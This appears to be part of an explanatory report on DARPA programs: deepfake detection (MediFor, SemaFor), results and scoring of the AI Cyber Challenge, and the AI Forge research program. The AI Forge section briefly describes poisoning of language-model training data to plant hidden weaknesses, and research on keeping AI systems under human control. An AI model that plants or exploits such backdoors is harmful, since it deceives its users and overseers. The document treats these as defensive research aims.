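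Some detectors could skip files they were not suited to, which raised their scores. Kitware's detector reached an AUC of 0.95 on images that had gone through social media processing, but it gave results for only 27% of them. Locating the altered part was harder still. On a scale where 0 means no relation to the truth and 1 means perfect accuracy, the best system scored 0.25 for locating changes within an image and 0.003 for locating them in time within a video.

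Mayachitra, the team with the highest image score, scored 0.81 on NIST's unfamiliar images. Its method had scored above 0.99 on the images the team used for training and validation. Later work on deepfakes had the same problem with unfamiliar material.

SemaFor followed in 2020, first under Turek and later under Wil Corvey, and ended in September 2024. By then generators could produce entire images, and the program's designers expected them to learn to hide statistical traces in the pixels. The generators were worse at keeping the content consistent. DARPA's *SemaFor* gives the example of a generated face with mismatched earrings. In an example from DARPA (2021), software might check whether the photograph in a news story about a protest matches the stated location and whether the text correctly describes the protesters' mood.

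SemaFor had three tasks. Detection meant determining whether someone had generated or manipulated an item, attribution whether it came from its supposed source, and characterization whether its purpose was malicious. Kitware, Purdue University, SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley led the four teams that worked on these tasks. Lockheed Martin led another team that combined the evidence into a prototype for analysts. Companies including Google and NVIDIA helped anticipate future fakes.

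DARPA's main argument for looking at meaning was that a forger has to get every detail right, while a defender needs to find only one mistake. This is too optimistic, because genuine media also contain oddities, such as a person who really is wearing two different earrings. If an analyst ran 20 independent detectors, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and treated any alarm as proof of forgery, about 64% of genuine items would be flagged as fake. The tools therefore have to combine evidence from many detectors, which is presumably why DARPA gave a whole team that job.

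One of the program's more original methods uses images to check where a news article came from. News sites compress their photographs in distinctive ways, so software can compare an article's images with the usual settings of the site that supposedly published it. Kitware's *DARPA SemaFor* credits the company's image analysis with helping to uncover Doppelganger, a Russian disinformation campaign. The version of the method in DARPA's *About Analytic Catalog*, a list of SemaFor's tools, assumes that an article comes from one of 30 known news sources, so it would assign an article from anywhere else to the wrong one.

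Judging intent is the hardest of the three tasks to do from the item alone, because satire and propaganda can use the same fake picture. Kitware built tools to tell the two apart but gives no accuracy figures.

SemaFor's overall performance is harder to judge than MediFor's because detailed public scores are scarce. In *Synthetic Media in the Information Battlespace*, Cassani and Bautista draw on 111 evaluation tasks and call for tools that explain their results and consider context. Cassani led the program's testing at Aptima, which later won a DARPA contract to bring SemaFor's tools to market, according to Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*. Aptima therefore has a commercial interest in tools it helped evaluate.

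DARPA announced in *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (March 2024) that the technology was ready to hand over, but some of it was already old. The catalog, last updated that month, includes an image detector trained before the arrival of diffusion models, which soon became the standard type of generator, and a text detector that covers language models only up to GPT-3.5. *Deepfake Media Generation and Detection in the Generative AI Era* (November 2024) tested leading detectors, though not specifically SemaFor's, and found that they failed to generalize to fakes from unseen generators.

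More recent research is a little more encouraging. Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, adjusted 0.03% of the parameters in an existing image model and got strong results on several unfamiliar sets of deepfakes. Training on real and fake versions of the same video was essential, because otherwise a detector can learn a shortcut, such as associating a particular person or room with fakes. They also found that newer academic test sets were not always harder than older ones, so good scores on them may be weak evidence that a detector can catch fakes from the latest generators.

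*When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) also deals with shortcuts, and proposes to stop image detectors from relying on semantic ones, such as which subjects tend to appear in fakes. This is compatible with SemaFor's approach of looking for contradictions, such as one between a caption and a photograph. As generators make fewer visible mistakes, contradictions between an item and the outside world may remain useful as evidence the longest.

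DARPA has handed much of the continuing work to others. Its *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) announced an agreement under which the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, runs AI FORCE, an open contest that began as part of SemaFor. Entrants must distinguish fully AI-generated images from authentic ones, which include photographs edited without AI. Audio researchers have held a similar contest. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (2025) describes a blind test with 21,000 recordings and 17 speech generators. The hardest task used fake speech that the organizers had processed to evade detection.

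## How does the office work with commercial AI companies?

The strongest AI models now come from companies. The office does not plan to train its own large models, so its researchers need access to the companies' models. In the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest that ran from 2023 to 2025, AI companies donated credits for their models while DARPA and its partners set the problems. The teams built software that found most of the flaws the organizers had planted in real programs. In AI Forge, which DARPA launched in June 2026, the companies also helped choose the problems. AI Forge does not appear to have funded a project yet.

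### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran AIxCC with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), because hospitals, banks and public utilities depend on open-source software that attackers can exploit. Each team had to build a cyber reasoning system, which finds and repairs security flaws without human help. AIxCC used real projects in the programming languages C and Java, whereas teams in a similar DARPA contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge (2014 to 2016), attacked and defended programs written specially for the event.

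Seven of 42 teams got through the semifinal in August 2024. In the final a year later, their systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenges, according to *SoK*, a detailed study of the contest (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). The organizers wrote most of the flaws by hand so that a language model could not have memorized them from its training data.

The challenges imitated ordinary software development. Sometimes a system had to search an entire project, as if the maintainers were about to release a new version, and sometimes it had to check only newly added code. It might also receive a security alert and have to decide whether the alert was genuine. The organizers gave the most credit for work that would save a maintainer time:

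| Submission | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 2 |
| A working patch | 6 |
| A correct verdict on a security alert | 1 |
| A correct link between the findings on one flaw | 7 |

A wrong link turned the reward for linking into a loss of the same size. For the other three kinds of submission, points fell steadily as time ran out:

*score* = *maximum* × (0.5 + *time left* / (2 × *time allowed*))

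A patch that arrived halfway through the period therefore earned 4.5 points instead of 6. The organizers then multiplied a team's total for each challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team lost 6% of its total if half its submissions were wrong and 32% if three-quarters were. The rule let teams experiment but discouraged them from submitting large numbers of guesses.

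The organizers tested each patch against their own triggering inputs and every one that any team had found for that flaw, so a patch that blocked only one example of an attack would usually fail.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Divided among the seven finalists, that is $50,000 per team from each company, or $150,000 per team in all. Zhang and colleagues give each team's total as $50,000, but their figure covers the scored round, so the earlier practice rounds may account for the difference. Each team also had $85,000 of computing on Microsoft's cloud. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

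### Why Team Atlanta won

Team Atlanta brought together researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. Its system, Atlantis, ran many independent methods at once. The team considered any method worth including if it could find something the others missed.

Security researchers often look for flaws by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until one crashes it. Fuzzing works poorly if the program accepts only inputs with a complicated structure, such as a PDF with a form inside it, because the program rejects most randomly altered inputs. A language model can read the code, work out the structure and write a short script that generates suitable inputs. Atlantis used both approaches, and its modules shared promising inputs so they could build on each other's progress.

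Once Atlantis had an input that triggered a flaw, it could use eight patching agents with different designs. It stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed its checks. Atlantis also used a language model to assess whether the patch addressed the cause of the flaw.

The other finalists made quite different choices:

| Team | Main idea | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Many independent methods at once | 392.8 |
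| Trail of Bits | Fixed workflows, with language models only where older tools fall short | 219.4 |
| Theori | Language-model agents with a lot of freedom | 210.7 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | A simple design with 23 language-model strategies | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 53 components covering every kind of task | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Mostly traditional fuzzing and program analysis | 105.0 |
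| Lacrosse | Several language models in parallel or as backups | 9.6 |

The scores are a poor guide to which idea was best, because several systems broke down. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but their systems stopped submitting results after the third and fourth of the seven phases. Lacrosse's system generated more than 1,200 triggering inputs for a single flaw and then crashed. 42-b3yond-6ug scored 70.1 points for finding flaws, second to Team Atlanta's 79.6, but a bug in its submission software left it with 14.2 points for patches. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Team Atlanta won mainly because its system kept working.

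Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before penalties, but it lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions and finished 8.7 points behind. The penalty dropped it out of second place and cost it $1.5 million in prize money.

The study is not an independent assessment, because its co-authors include Taesoo Kim of Team Atlanta and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which helped organize the contest. But its conclusions are not especially favorable to Team Atlanta, the winner. Zhang and colleagues later tried simpler tools on the same 63 flaws. Ordinary fuzzing found 34, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, patched 33 using a model from February 2025. These tests were easier than the contest, because the researchers pointed the fuzzer at the right part of each project and gave Claude Code an input that triggered each flaw. Still, the researchers estimate that a system that reliably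 applied such basic methods would have finished in the top three.

The language models helped the contestants find, between them, 22 flaws that ordinary fuzzing had missed. Fifteen of these were in challenges about newly added code, where a model could read the change and work out how to exploit it. But five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their model credits, and Trail of Bits came second while deliberately avoiding high-end reasoning models.

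### What the final found

The seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA first gave the total number of planted flaws as 70, which made the rates 77% and 61%. It later corrected the total to 63, which raised them to 86% and 68%. (The corrected announcement describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but it is a share of all 63. Teams patched about 80% of the flaws they identified.)

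At the semifinal, the rates had been 37% and 25%. Some of the improvement probably came from easier conditions. In the semifinal, teams had to work in a tightly restricted computing environment and could submit a patch only for a flaw they had triggered themselves. The organizers dropped both restrictions for the final and held three practice rounds beforehand.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, of which teams patched 11. Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the full competition database, later counted 25 found and 12 patched. Their count is probably more complete, though they do not explain the difference.

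Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 per competition task. DARPA compared this cost with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is loose because companies pay bounties only for flaws that someone has found, while the $152 average includes tasks where the system failed. DARPA's announcement also does not define a task. Based on the shares of its budgets that it used, Team Atlanta spent about $103,000 on the final, or nearly $2,000 for each of the 53 challenges, so DARPA must have counted tasks in some other way or left out some of the cost.

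Patch quality is a more serious problem. A patch can stop a crash and pass every automatic test, yet leave the cause in place or change what the program does. Zhang and colleagues had two people review every patch that passed the automatic checks in their own experiments. The reviewers rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches and 26 of 57 from an agent specialized in security. The contestants mostly did better, but incorrect patches were still common. The contest's scoring relied on tests, so the 43 patches met a lower standard than a careful maintainer would apply.

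The contest could not show which techniques worked best. Teams sent the organizers incomplete logs, and most systems mixed so many methods that nobody could tell which one had found a particular flaw. The contest also did not test whether the systems could work fully independently, because the organizers supplied the tools for building each project and the entry points for testing it. It revealed little about open models, which anyone can download and modify. Teams had free credits for commercial models, so they had little reason to invest in open ones, and only one team used an open model that it had adapted itself.

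### After the contest

Four teams released their systems as open-source software on the day of the results, and the other three agreed to release theirs later. DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to teams that integrated the technology into software used in critical infrastructure.

Adopting the finalists' systems takes more than downloading the code. The finalists designed them for large groups of cloud computers, but the maintainers of a small project may need something cheap that runs on a single machine. OSS-CRS, a project from a Georgia Tech laboratory, is an attempt to make such systems easier to use. Zhang and colleagues took the fuzzer and the specialized patching agent for their experiments from OSS-CRS, so researchers at least have reused some of the technology.

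Maintainers would also have to check each automatic patch for subtle mistakes. Zhang and colleagues needed two person-weeks to review the 110 patches from their experiments.

### AI Forge

AI Forge supports research on the AI models themselves. America's AI Action Plan, a White House policy document from July 2025, called for DARPA to lead a program on interpretability (understanding why a model behaves as it does), control and adversarial robustness. DARPA developed AI Forge with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and worked closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's name now includes "Super Intelligence" after the September 2026 order, but the program's home page, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, still used the name AI Forge in late November.

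Matthew Marge, the program manager, wants to combine the scale of commercial AI with research for military and intelligence missions, which he called "difficult to pursue in either environment alone" in DARPA's launch statement. The government provides the money, and universities do the research. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the forum and signs the contracts, and a Governing Council chooses the projects, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Researchers get access to leading models and large amounts of computing, which the program budgets separately from the rest of a project. It is unclear whether AI companies will donate this access, as they did for AIxCC, or charge for it.

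The problems came largely from a workshop in January 2026, where eight frontier AI companies met the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the report that followed, sets out 15 challenges, five for each subject.

One of the interpretability challenges concerns AI agents that fail only after a long series of steps. The cause may be a small event much earlier, such as misleading outside information. DARPA wants tools that can find the cause through experiments, without access to the model's internal workings, and keep records good enough to establish who was responsible. Such tools would be especially useful with commercial models, because a company may not give its customers that access.

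Research on control is about keeping AI systems within the limits that people set and making sure that people can correct them.

One challenge in robustness, the subject of the earlier GARD program, is poisoned training data. Developers train large models on so much material from the internet that they probably cannot check it all. DARPA warns that an attacker may need only a small number of malicious files to plant a hidden weakness, however large the training set, so adding more clean data would not necessarily prevent the attack. It wants researchers to assume that some data is bad and limit how much any suspect portion can influence the model. They could also test the model for signs of a hidden weakness, even if they never find the files that caused it.

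DARPA plans to update the challenges every six months. For the second cycle, it reduced them to nine and added a fourth subject, assurance, which covers checking difficult results and deciding whether a system still deserves trust as conditions change. The new subject partly reorganizes existing problems. For example, checking scientific results that exceed human expertise moved there from interpretability.

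In its request for information, DARPA described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year, but the first cycle capped projects at $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead. Only US universities and military academies can lead a project, and each may submit one proposal per cycle. Companies can join as partners if Riverside Research approves.

Universities were keen, and DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request. The first cycle had closed by late August 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. The program's website listed no active projects at that time, and DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards since. The website may be out of date, because in late November it still listed 23 October as the date for a new schedule.

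### Would companies do this research anyway?

DARPA argues that the problems AI Forge works on have no immediate commercial payoff and are therefore "underfunded and under-explored". This is convincing for needs specific to government, such as connecting AI to old military systems or meeting military certification standards, but less so for poisoned data or agents that fail after many steps, since a bank or hospital using the same models would have the same problems.

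A better argument is that companies may spend too little on research that would help their competitors just as much. DARPA seems to have this partly in mind when it calls the work "pre-competitive". It also requires projects to share their results under permissive open-source licenses, which would let every company use them.

The program may be too small to meet its most ambitious goals. DARPA expects to fund several projects a year. Excluding computing, five projects at the first cycle's ceiling would cost $7.5 million, less than the $8.5 million in prizes for AIxCC's top three teams. Project leaders have to spend only 20% of their time on the work. One of the challenges is to develop a broadly applicable science of what causes a model's behavior, which no team is likely to do in a year. DARPA's more realistic hope is that small projects will show companies which ideas are worth a larger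 investment.

The companies' influence could also be a problem. They helped define the challenges, and researchers will depend on them for access to the strongest models. DARPA tells the companies that by taking part they can "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems", which would give them a say in how others check their products. They know the models best, so leaving them out would probably make the research worse, but they have an interest in tests that their products can pass.

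Some people concerned with AI safety welcome the arrangement. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the program's work a crucial step toward getting alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, into government and military use. How well the program can resist pressure from companies will depend a good deal on the Governing Council. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors and well over a hundred universities as participants, but names no companies or council members.
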